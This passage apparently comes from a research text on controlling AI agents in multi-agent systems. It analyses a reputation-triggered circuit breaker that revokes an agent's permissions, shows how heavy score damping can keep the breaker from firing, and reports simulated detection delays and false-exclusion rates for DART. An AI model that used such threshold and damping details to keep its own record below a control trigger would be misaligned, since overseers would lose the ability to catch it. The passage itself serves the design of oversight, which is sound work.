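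Tomašev and colleagues propose a circuit breaker that withdraws an agent's permissions when its reputation drops sharply. They also suggest damping reputation updates so that tasks do not keep moving back and forth between agents. The two measures can conflict, because a heavily damped score might never drop sharply enough to trigger the circuit breaker. If λ is the weight a moving average gives to the previous score, ten failures in a row would lower the average from 0.80 to 0.28 with λ at 0.9, but only to 0.72 with λ at 0.99.

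Using a separate measure of recent results, as DART does, would avoid this conflict. In further simulations by Kumal and colleagues, increasing the number of recent tasks in this measure from 3 to 20 delayed detection from about 6 rounds to 48. A low threshold for exclusion caught bad agents in about 7 rounds but excluded 13.2% of honest agents. Higher thresholds avoided these false alarms but took up to about 16 rounds. False alarms are particularly harmful in DART because exclusion is permanent, and a short run of failures may be enough to exclude a good agent.
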